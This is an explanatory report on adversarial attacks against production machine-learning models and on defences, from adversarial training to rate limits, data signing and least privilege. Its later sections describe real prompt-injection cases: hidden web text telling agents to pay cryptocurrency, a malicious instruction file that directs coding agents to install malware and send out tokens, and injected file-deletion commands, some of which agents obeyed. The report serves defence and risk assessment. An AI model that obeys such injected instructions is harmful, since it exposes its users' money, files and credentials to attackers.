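# Managing the risk of adversarial inputs to machine learning models in production

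## What adversarial inputs are and why no training method removes them

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately shaped to make a machine learning model give an output its operator does not want. For example, a fraudster might split one large payment into several small ones to get past a fraud detector, or a spammer might pad an advertisement with words from ordinary office mail. Researchers constructed such inputs for spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

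A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. One common explanation of adversarial inputs is that the trained function relies on correlations that hold in ordinary data but have little to do with what a person would look at. An attacker can break such a correlation while barely changing the picture, program or message.

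### Kinds of attack

Evasion attacks a deployed model through its inputs, without altering its training. In 2022, according to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driver's licences to get past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. Other documented cases are just as crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

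Poisoning corrupts the data an operator uses to train or retrain a model. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift what its spam filter treated as spam, so that other malicious mail would get through later. They could do this because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after launch.

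In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a copy that behaves similarly. For example, someone might feed sentences to an online translation service and train a rival model on the translations. Theft is often a step towards an evasion attack, which the attacker can prepare in private using the copy.

Two further attacks target language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In one published example, the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies information that it withholds when the word is typed normally.

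Prompt injection usually harms the user. The attacker hides instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email, that make it act against the user's intent. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might open a message with a hidden instruction to forward other messages to the attacker. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never types anything into the system, and they class jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks.

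### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The literature sorts the attacker's knowledge into three levels.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and parameters, and any defence around the model. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. They usually assume the same knowledge for an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence.

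A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can, but this is often enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the final label, without a confidence score. An attacker can also carry out a transfer attack by training a substitute model, finding an adversarial input that fools it, and using that input on the real target.

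Grey-box covers everything in between. Many companies build their image classifiers on the same few public networks, so an outsider can guess the design without knowing the final parameters. But having to guess makes an attack much less likely to succeed. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an experiment in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for white-box attacks.

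### The attacker's problem

For a classifier, the evasion problem has a short mathematical form. Given an input $x$ whose correct output is $y$, the attacker looks for an altered version $A(x)$ such that

$$\|A(x) - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(A(x)) \ne y .$$

Here $f$ is the model, the double bars denote the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single number in the input, so for colour values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 means no value changes by more than 8. With $p = 2$, the size is the ordinary straight-line distance.

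The limit approximates a practical constraint, such as that the altered photograph must still look like the same face to a guard, or that the altered malware must still run. Without some limit, the problem is trivial. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. Numerical distance is a poor proxy for the practical constraint on programs and text, because even a tiny change may leave a file that no longer works.

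A simple example shows why small changes are enough. Suppose a model scores an image by adding up 3,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9, even though no pixel has changed much. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but over short distances they often behave enough like it for the same attack to work.

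A white-box attacker uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each input number, to find the directions that increase the error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in such a direction and moves the input back within the limit if the step went past it. A black-box attacker can estimate the same directions from the model's answers to queries.

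### Training against the worst permitted change

Robust training is any training meant to keep a model's outputs correct under attack. The main kind is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single objective. It starts from $W$, the worst loss that the attacker can cause on one input:

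$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training then looks for the parameters that keep this worst loss low on average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \, W(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the input $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those no larger than $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model, with parameters $\theta$, predicts the correct output $y$ for the altered input. The "max" selects the permitted change that gives the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over pairs of inputs and correct outputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data the model is meant to handle. The "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

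In practice the two halves alternate. The developer takes a batch of training examples, runs PGD against the current model, and replaces each example with its attacked version, keeping the original, correct label. An ordinary training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those attacked examples. Because this step changes the model, the developer has to run PGD again for the next batch.

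The objective guarantees that if the worst loss $W$ is close to zero for an input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model on that input. In practice, training does not make $W$ that small for every input. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 gave the right answer for only 45.8% of images under their strongest attack. Later methods have improved on that figure. But even a low measured loss would not establish the guarantee, because PGD finds a damaging change without proving that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, saw very similar losses every time, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse changes could still exist.

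### Why the protection stays partial

The objective depends on $\mathcal{S}$, which the developer has to choose before the attacker chooses anything. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that image models trained for one attack strength degrade substantially at another. It proposes training a single network across a range of strengths, and on CIFAR10 this network did better than the other models in every comparison at a strength they weren't trained for. This helps when the developer doesn't know how large the attacker's change will be, but it is less clear what it does when the attacker makes a different kind of change.

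Training against one kind of change sometimes protects a model against another, but an operator cannot count on this. The digit network kept much of its accuracy against changes measured by straight-line distance, though it had never been trained for them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware detectors against PGD, which adjusts every pixel of an image slightly, and MalGuise, which rewrites parts of a program while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. Training against PGD gave no consistent protection from MalGuise, and permitting larger changes did not reliably help. This matters to a company that sells malware detection because criminals need files that run, and a good score against pixel changes is little evidence that a detector will catch those files.

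Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, usually falls as well. A robust model can't rely on weak correlations that help on normal data but that an attacker could exploit. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Training also takes more computation, since every example needs its own multi-step attack and the network generally has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that when the network was too small, training against a strong attack could produce a model that gave the same answer for every input.

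*Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls adversarial training the most reliable defence available, but shows that adversarial inputs built on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models than those built on ordinary ones. The older CIFAR10 results agree. PGD attacks built on a robust copy of the network cut the network's accuracy to 64.2%, while those built on an ordinary copy left it at 86.0%. A company that publishes a robust model, or has one stolen, may therefore give attackers a better tool for attacking other models.

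Other methods do not remove adversarial inputs either. Vassilev and colleagues name two alternatives to adversarial training that have held up and that offer proofs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. This certifies some inputs against changes of a limited straight-line size, but it reduces accuracy. Formal verification checks mathematically that no permitted change alters the output, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks. Like the objective above, both proofs hold only for changes specified in advance.

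Most other defences have a poor record. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and a later team circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. Building a reliable detector is as hard as building a robust classifier. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

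For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to jailbreaks. In March 2025, they also judged current models highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. Newer models may resist better, but the theoretical result still applies to them. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that such attacks can succeed, and to restrict what a model can access and do accordingly. They still recommend testing before release, since a model that is harder to attack will deter some attackers.

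### The model and the system around it

If training cannot remove every adversarial input, the rest of the system has to provide some of the protection. Raff and colleagues distinguish robustness from security, which people often conflate. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs under attack. Security is broader and includes the infrastructure and processes an operator uses to maintain, validate and deploy the model. In one of their cases, a face recognition company misconfigured a web service and exposed its code and training data, which could have given any outsider the knowledge of a white-box attacker. A correctly configured server would have been the first line of defence there, and robust training the second.

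The distinction matters because operators want to reduce risk, which Raff and colleagues define as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. If an operator puts the chance of a successful attack this year at 10% and the loss at $500,000, the risk is $50,000 a year. Requiring verified accounts might halve the chance, and delaying large payouts might halve the loss. Either measure would then reduce the risk to $25,000 a year without changing the model.

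Multiplying probability by loss has weaknesses as a measure of risk. A 1% chance of losing $5 million gives an expected loss of $50,000, but a small firm that could survive losing $50,000 might not survive losing $5 million. The probability is also usually a guess. Raff and colleagues relied partly on judgement for the values in their comparison of attack types. NIST's taxonomy sets no acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that it depends too much on the application.

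Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, but they make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models end up inside other firms' products. Whether a given operator is an exception depends on its own figures, which change once it has put cheaper protections in place. The operator therefore first finds out which models an attacker can reach and what the attacker could gain, then adds the cheaper protections, and then calculates whether robust training would be worth its cost given the remaining risk. If it would, the operator trains the model and tests it. Either way, someone has to monitor the model in use, retrain it as attacks and ordinary inputs change, and respond when an attack gets through.

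## Finding where attackers can reach a model and what they would gain

The assessment starts with a list of every model in use, including small models inside larger systems, so that none goes unprotected because it was forgotten. Gmail, for example, uses a small model to identify the file type of each attachment, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes attacks on that model. Raff and colleagues advise companies to have their own staff or an outside specialist review each application that relies on machine learning, and to write down which attacks on it are plausible and under what circumstances.

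### Questions to ask about each model

Evasion is possible only if the attacker controls some of the model's input, so the operator traces each input back to its source. In a fraud model, the customer chooses the amount and time of a payment, but the bank supplies the age of the account, which is much harder to fake. Control can also be indirect. A stranger who sends an email to an office supplies input to every model that later processes the office's mail.

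The operator then checks who sees the outputs, because an attacker learns from them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who see only its decision. A score shows the attacker whether a small change to the input helped, even when the decision stays the same.

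Attacking a model is much easier with a copy of it. If the operator downloaded the model from a public repository or ships it inside a product, an attacker can study a copy in private and send only the finished input to the real system. If the training data is public, an attacker can train a substitute model on it and prepare a transfer attack, which uses inputs designed to fool the substitute against the real model.

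The value of a successful attack depends on how often the attacker can repeat it. Suppose a fraudster gains $200 from each payment that gets past the model, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each attempt uses up a stolen card number that cost $5. The average gain is $20 − $5 = $15 per attempt, or $15,000 for 1,000 attempts. If the attack took $10,000 of skilled work to prepare, the fraudster makes a profit. If account limits stop the fraudster after 300 attempts, the gain is only $4,500 and the attack loses money. The operator has to estimate its own loss separately, because an attacker can cause damage without gaining anything, for example by deleting a company's files.

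Finally, the operator should check whether the attacker has an easier route to the same goal. Raff and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model reports cancer. Anyone with enough access to do that undetected could more easily change the patient's written record. Malware authors can get past antivirus software without machine learning, by scrambling a program's contents with cheap "packing" tools. Where an easier route exists, the operator should usually close it first. However, Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route.

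The table below gives plausible answers for three systems at an imaginary online retailer.

| | Fraud model | Internal demand forecast | Assistant that reads staff email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the inputs? | Customers, for most details of an order | Staff; customers only through what they buy | Anyone who can send an email |
| Who sees the outputs? | The customer learns whether the order went through | The retailer's planners | The user, and anyone the assistant writes to |
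| Is a copy public? | No | No | Often, since many companies can use the same language model |
| What is a success worth? | The goods, again and again until someone notices | Very little to most outsiders | Whatever the mailbox contains and the assistant is able to do |
| Is there an easier route? | Taking over a trusted customer's account | Stealing a planner's password | Tricking a member of staff directly |

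The forecast can go to the bottom of the list. An outsider could distort it by placing large orders and cancelling them, but would have little reason to. The fraud model needs more attention because people who want to defeat it already deal with the retailer every day, and they learn something about how it works from each order.

The assistant has the widest exposure of the three. An attacker needs no account and no knowledge of the model, and the possible loss grows with every permission the retailer grants. An assistant that can only summarise messages might mislead its user, but one that can also send them could leak the contents of the mailbox. Such access is already common among consumers. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a survey in which 36% had given an AI agent (a language model that can take actions with software tools) access to their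 email, and 20% to financial accounts.

### Tracing attacks through several systems

Looking at one model at a time can miss an attack that passes through several systems. Bitton and colleagues list 15 components of a typical production system, including the raw data store, the labelling process, the trained model repository and the service that monitors model performance. For each known attack, they record which components the attacker must reach and what the attacker must know. A transfer attack, for example, requires data similar to the training data, a general understanding of the task, and the ability to see the model's decisions. Poisoning requires a way to write to the training data.

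Security teams can combine such requirements in an attack graph. They describe their network as a set of facts, such as which software each computer runs, which files each account can change and which computers can connect to each other. Rules specify what an attacker in one position can do next. Software then applies the rules repeatedly to find the paths from the attacker's starting point to a chosen goal.

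MulVAL, an existing tool for finding attack paths, treats a file of training data like any other file. Bitton and colleagues extended it because someone who changes training data can influence decisions far beyond the computer that stores the file. In the retailer's case, an attacker might use an analyst's stolen password to reach the records of past orders and relabel some fraudulent orders as honest. After the retailer retrained its fraud model on the altered records, the new model would let similar orders pass. The retailer could block this path by restricting who can edit the records.

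The method also gives each attack a severity score, which Bitton and colleagues derive from security experts' rankings of the attack's attributes, so the scores depend on who the experts are. The list of threats dates from 2021 and has no category for prompt injection, so a company with an email assistant would have to add its own rules. One such rule might be that anyone who can email a user can attempt any action the assistant is allowed to take. A company with two or three models may need only the questions above.

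### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues rated nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge for an average company. They use "inversion" for attacks that extract information about a model or its training data, and they give four verdicts:

- Realistic: the attacker could reasonably expect to succeed, and a robust model would be an important defence.
- Unrealistic: the attack is unlikely unless the operator has been negligent.
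- Solvable: the attack could happen, but available tools greatly reduce the risk without a robust model.
- Impractical: the attacker would need so much information that the attack isn't worth its cost.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
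| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

The words in brackets are their estimates of how likely an attack is, based on each scenario and their own judgement rather than a count of incidents. They stress that an attack they call impractical for the average company may be a real concern for a particular one.

The table's near-zero rating for poisoning is hard to reconcile with two incidents. Spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter, and attackers poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it classified harmless files as malware, an incident cited in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). Raff and colleagues also excluded from their case studies attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Operators still need to consider these attacks, because they do the same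 damage.

The assumption in the white-box column, that detailed knowledge of the model is hard to get, is false for a company that publishes its model or sells it inside a product. One of the eight published cases that Raff and colleagues examine shows the difference.

Cylance, an antivirus product, combined a machine learning detector with a list of trusted content to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product and copied strings from the list into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Anyone could have done the same, because home users can buy the software. Raff and colleagues regard robust training as one of the few workable remedies here, and say it was reportedly part of the fix. The attack closely resembles the old trick of padding spam with words from ordinary mail, so the vendor could have anticipated it.

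Proofpoint's commercial spam filter added information about its assessment, including scores, to the headers of the emails it processed. Researchers used this information to train a copy of the model and carry out a transfer attack on the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider no particular remedy necessary because other parts of Proofpoint's detection system remained in place, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own response. The case still shows why operators should check their outputs for details that could help an attacker, and removing unnecessary scores from email headers takes little effort.

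The researchers in both cases reported the weakness to the vendor. Criminals took money in only one of the eight cases. They stole $77 million in China by defeating the face recognition that a government tax office used to approve invoices. They obtained photographs of other people and used deepfakes, which are computer-generated moving images, to make the faces respond as a live person would. Raff and colleagues blame the decision to rely on faces at all, and suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. A more robust face model might not have helped much, because the deepfakes showed the face that the model was meant to accept.

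Raff and colleagues' argument about theft is weaker. Researchers had copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages by querying it. Raff and colleagues reply that a service with over 100 languages has over 5,000 pairs, and that a thief who had to repeat the attack for each pair might as well build a translation system from scratch. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone would steal the whole service. However, a rival might want only the most profitable pair, and an attacker who needs a copy to prepare an evasion attack can stop after copying the model for one pair.

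### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Most academic attacks use gradients to find the change to an input that does the most damage. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals rarely do this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by gradient-based attacks or by the kind of adversarial inputs that academics study. They then examined three systems for which industry could supply evidence.

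Attackers used cropped and blurred images to confuse a commercial phishing-page detector. In July 2022, the detector marked about 9,000 samples as uncertain. Most of the phishing pages among them were simply unlike anything in its training data, and the tricks the attackers used have been known for decades.

Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. The detector uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. It also delays its response and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block, or whether a machine learning model was involved. An attack that needs hundreds of clear answers from one model would be difficult against such a system.

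The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers are wrong to measure an attack's cost by queries alone, since a criminal also pays for working time. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that computing an adversarial input costs little compared with building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common signature. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in money.

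Surveys from the same period found that practitioners paid little attention to such attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a larger questionnaire study, concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents.

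Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had tested their models against attack before release or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring them for attacks afterwards. It was often unclear whether the machine learning team or the security team was responsible. Many of those interviewed worked on sales forecasts and similar models, which few people have reason to attack, so the results are weak evidence about fraud teams at banks.

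These surveys also weaken the argument based on the lack of recorded incidents. If the people who run models don't look for attacks, few attacks will reach a public database, and Mink and colleagues warn that the known cases may understate the total. The phishing data has a similar gap because it contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so an attack that produced a confident wrong answer wouldn't be in it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect intruders in computer networks, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for evidence.

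Attackers don't need to compute gradients to exploit the weaknesses that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and starts again from there. This takes more attempts, but it needs no access to the model's parameters. So even if few attackers use gradients, others may still exploit the errors that researchers find with them.

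The record up to 2023 is good evidence that low-effort attacks work and that criminals prefer them, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses high-effort ones. An operator would therefore first consider simple tricks that need no special skill, then computed attacks if success would be valuable enough to an attacker to justify the work.

### Prompt injection in the wild

Attackers have less need for a model's gradients now that language models can be attacked in plain words. Even the easiest attacks used to require some knowledge of the filter or the field. A prompt injection may need only a sentence telling an AI agent to ignore its previous instructions, placed where the agent will read it.

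Two security teams published evidence of indirect prompt injection on the open web in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched an archive that grows by 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and the security company Forcepoint looked for typical phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Both found many harmless examples, such as instructions to "tweet like a bird". Others were attempts to steal data or delete files. Google measured a 32% relative increase in malicious examples between November 2025 and February 2026, but this doesn't show how common they are. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that the attackers shared tools.

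Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes an injected instruction that gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and every step needed to make the payment. Another tried to make a coding assistant delete all the files it could reach. Pages like these have no effect on an agent without payment details or access to files, so the permissions an operator grants largely determine whether the attack matters.

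*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site was disguised as the download page for a programming library. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* explains that its operators placed text outside the visible area of the page, where an agent would read it but a person wouldn't see it. In that text, they told the agent to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the attackers chose small sums to stay below agents' spending limits.

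Zscaler gave the page to an agent in an isolated test environment and tried 26 language models in turn. Four of them made the payment, which shows that the attack can work. However, a successful theft from an agent's owner is not well documented. The attackers' real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers a case that came closer to causing damage. The company Forever Security said it had found a malicious instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name and follow the instructions in them, which in this case were to install malware and send out login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful harm, but it could not determine how the file got there. Its researchers later reproduced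 the attack on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection and have an interest in making the threat look large, but the malicious pages and files are concrete evidence that attackers are trying.

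Researchers' demonstrations prove that an attack route exists, but not how often criminals use it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. In another demonstration, the security firm Salt Labs got an agent called Manus to run code hidden in an email, and Manus warned its user only after the code had run. According to TechRadar, the flaw has since been fixed. An operator whose system has the same design as one broken in a demonstration should assume that criminals can break it the same way, but should leave demonstrations out of any count of attacks used to estimate probability.

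### Who has most reason to worry

Raff and colleagues name three kinds of organisation at especially high risk of attacks on their models. The first is any organisation that offers attackers a large reward. The main example is banks and other financial institutions, which face continual attacks and where a single success can justify a lot of preparation. Experts at a 2022 workshop also expected attacks wherever defeating a model would bring a clear financial benefit or give a state a strategic advantage, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023).

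Companies that supply models to others are also at high risk, particularly once their products have sold well. An attacker who compromises a supplier's model may be able to reach all the customers who build on it. The supplier also has less control over the consequences, because it may not know what its customers use the model to decide or what other checks they have.

Governments and their suppliers are the remaining group. Their opponents include other states, which have the money and staff to try many routes at once and can afford an attack that would never make a profit. Governments can therefore rely less on the usual argument that a criminal would choose something cheaper.

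An attack on a hospital's diagnostic model could kill a patient, but Raff and colleagues point out that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. They say that attacking a hospital's models would take more effort for less money. A hospital or any small firm can still fall victim to prompt injection if it gives an agent access to its mail or payments, because an attacker who hides instructions on a public web page doesn't need to choose a victim in advance.

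## Cheaper protections outside the model

Once operators know which models attackers can reach, they can often lower the risk without retraining any of them. Some protections make attacks harder, and others limit the loss when an attack succeeds. Raff and colleagues recommend trying these protections before robust training. They base this on case studies and argument, and did not measure how much any of the protections helps. They acknowledge that each has a drawback, usually inconvenience for users or extra work for staff.

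### Limiting access and answers

The operator can require a verified account, a payment card or a cryptographic access key before it accepts any input. Raff and colleagues say that getting past this barrier should take more effort or risk than attacking the model, because the barrier then sets the minimum effort or risk of an attack.

A rate limit caps the number of inputs each account may submit in a given time. How well it works depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries and the operator allows 20 per account per day. The attack would take 50 days with one account, but an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in a day. At $5 per account, those 50 accounts would cost $250. If the operator checks identity documents and a false identity costs $100, the total rises to $5,000. The same limit would block an honest business that needs 200 queries a day,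 so someone has to handle requests for exceptions.

Rate limits do little against a transfer attack, which needs few queries to the real model. Requiring registration doesn't hinder someone who hides instructions for AI agents on a public web page.

The operator can also withhold the confidence score and return only a decision, so that an attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped. Raff and colleagues suggest that the face recognition company that exposed its code and data could have reduced its risk by returning only "match" or "no match". Withholding scores is a drawback for customers who use them, such as a bank that sets its own threshold for blocking payments. It also slows attackers down without stopping them, because some attacks need only the decision. The operator can also keep its preprocessing of inputs secret.

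For models trained on confidential records, Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that an outsider can learn very little about any one person's record from the model's answers. It works best when no record stands out, so they suggest merging rare categories into a single "other" class. The noise and the merging both make the answers less useful. Differential privacy only slows an attacker who wants to copy the model, and it doesn't defend against evasion.

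### Rules and second checks

A fraudster who splits one large payment into several small ones may get each of them past a fraud model. A simple daily spending limit for new accounts would still stop most of the money. Raff and colleagues recommend adding hand-written rules like this, chosen so that an attacker who gets around one check runs into another.

The benefit of adding a rule depends on whether it misses the same inputs as the model. Suppose the model misses 10% of fraudulent payments and the rule misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, only 5% of fraudulent payments get past both. If every payment that fools the model also satisfies the rule, the figure stays at 10%. The rule will also block some honest customers, such as a new customer who buys a laptop and a phone on the same day.

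A second check can rely on something an attacker can't get by changing the model's input, such as a cryptographic key. The customer's device signs each request using a secret number, and the operator verifies the signature with a matching public number. A deepfake like those in the Chinese tax office fraud does not help an attacker produce that signature. However, registering people and issuing keys takes staff time, and people lose their keys. Attackers may then target the procedure for replacing lost keys.

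A call-back is a cheaper check for occasional large payments. An employee calls the customer on a number already on file and asks whether the request is genuine. The check fails if the attacker has changed that number or has tricked the customer into confirming. The operator can reduce the first risk by not using recently changed numbers.

Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two attacks by academics. In one, researchers fooled a voice recognition system by playing a specially made sound while someone spoke. The attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone, and the operator could block it by accepting calls only from registered phones. In the other, researchers defeated face recognition by sticking a printed pattern on a hat. Raff and colleagues argue that a person could crop the sticker out of the image, and that wearing it would attract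 attention. This argument is convincing for a staffed border gate, but less so for a camera that nobody watches.

### Sending cases to people

An operator can send a case to a human reviewer when the model's score is close to the threshold or when a mistake would have serious consequences. It should use both criteria, because a successful attack may produce a wrong answer with a score far from the threshold. Random audits can catch some of the cases that neither criterion selects.

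Human review takes a lot of staff time. A retailer that reviews 2% of its 10,000 daily orders has 200 cases a day, which at five minutes each take nearly 17 hours, or the work of about two full-time employees. An attacker who submits another 400 borderline orders triples the queue, and the reviewers then have to rush or keep honest customers waiting. Reviewers also need information that wasn't in the model's input, such as a conversation with the customer. Someone who sees only the same altered input and the model's output has little reason to disagree with it.

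### Signing the training data

Raff and colleagues propose protecting training data from tampering by signing each example together with its label. When a retailer's staff mark an order as fraudulent, the labelling system computes a digital signature over the order and the word "fraudulent". Software checks every signature before each training run. If someone has since changed the label to "honest", or altered a single digit of the order, the check fails. The retailer then knows that the data was attacked or accidentally corrupted, and can go back to an earlier copy.

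This would expose the attacker in the previous section who used an analyst's stolen password to relabel past orders, unless the password also gave access to the signing key. Signing each pair separately does not reveal deletions, so the retailer should also sign a list of everything in the collection.

Signatures cannot catch data that was already poisoned when the operator signed it. Raff and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can poison data before then. The attacker can submit examples that staff label correctly but that still distort the trained model, or get hired as a labeller and assign wrong labels. Having several people label each example makes the second attack harder, but multiplies the cost of labelling. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail is always exposed to the first attack, because attackers write some of its training data. For Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Raff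 and colleagues recommend reviewing the incoming data and each model update before release, which they consider cheap compared with the damage.

Another suggested protection is to keep the original data on storage with no network connection and give developers a working copy that contains hidden marks. The marks don't prevent theft, but if someone trains a model on a stolen copy, the owner may be able to use them to prove where the data came from and act against the thief.

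### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Most of the measures so far assume that the attacker deals directly with the operator. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker only has to write something that an agent will read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that such attacks may never be fully stopped, so designers should reduce both their likelihood and their impact.

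David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. David C therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an attacker can trick into using authority the attacker lacks. He says the task may not suit a language model if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

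He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, the model's privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't delete files on a company's server, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is a strict form of least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that sorts incoming mail needs to read and label messages, but not send or delete them.

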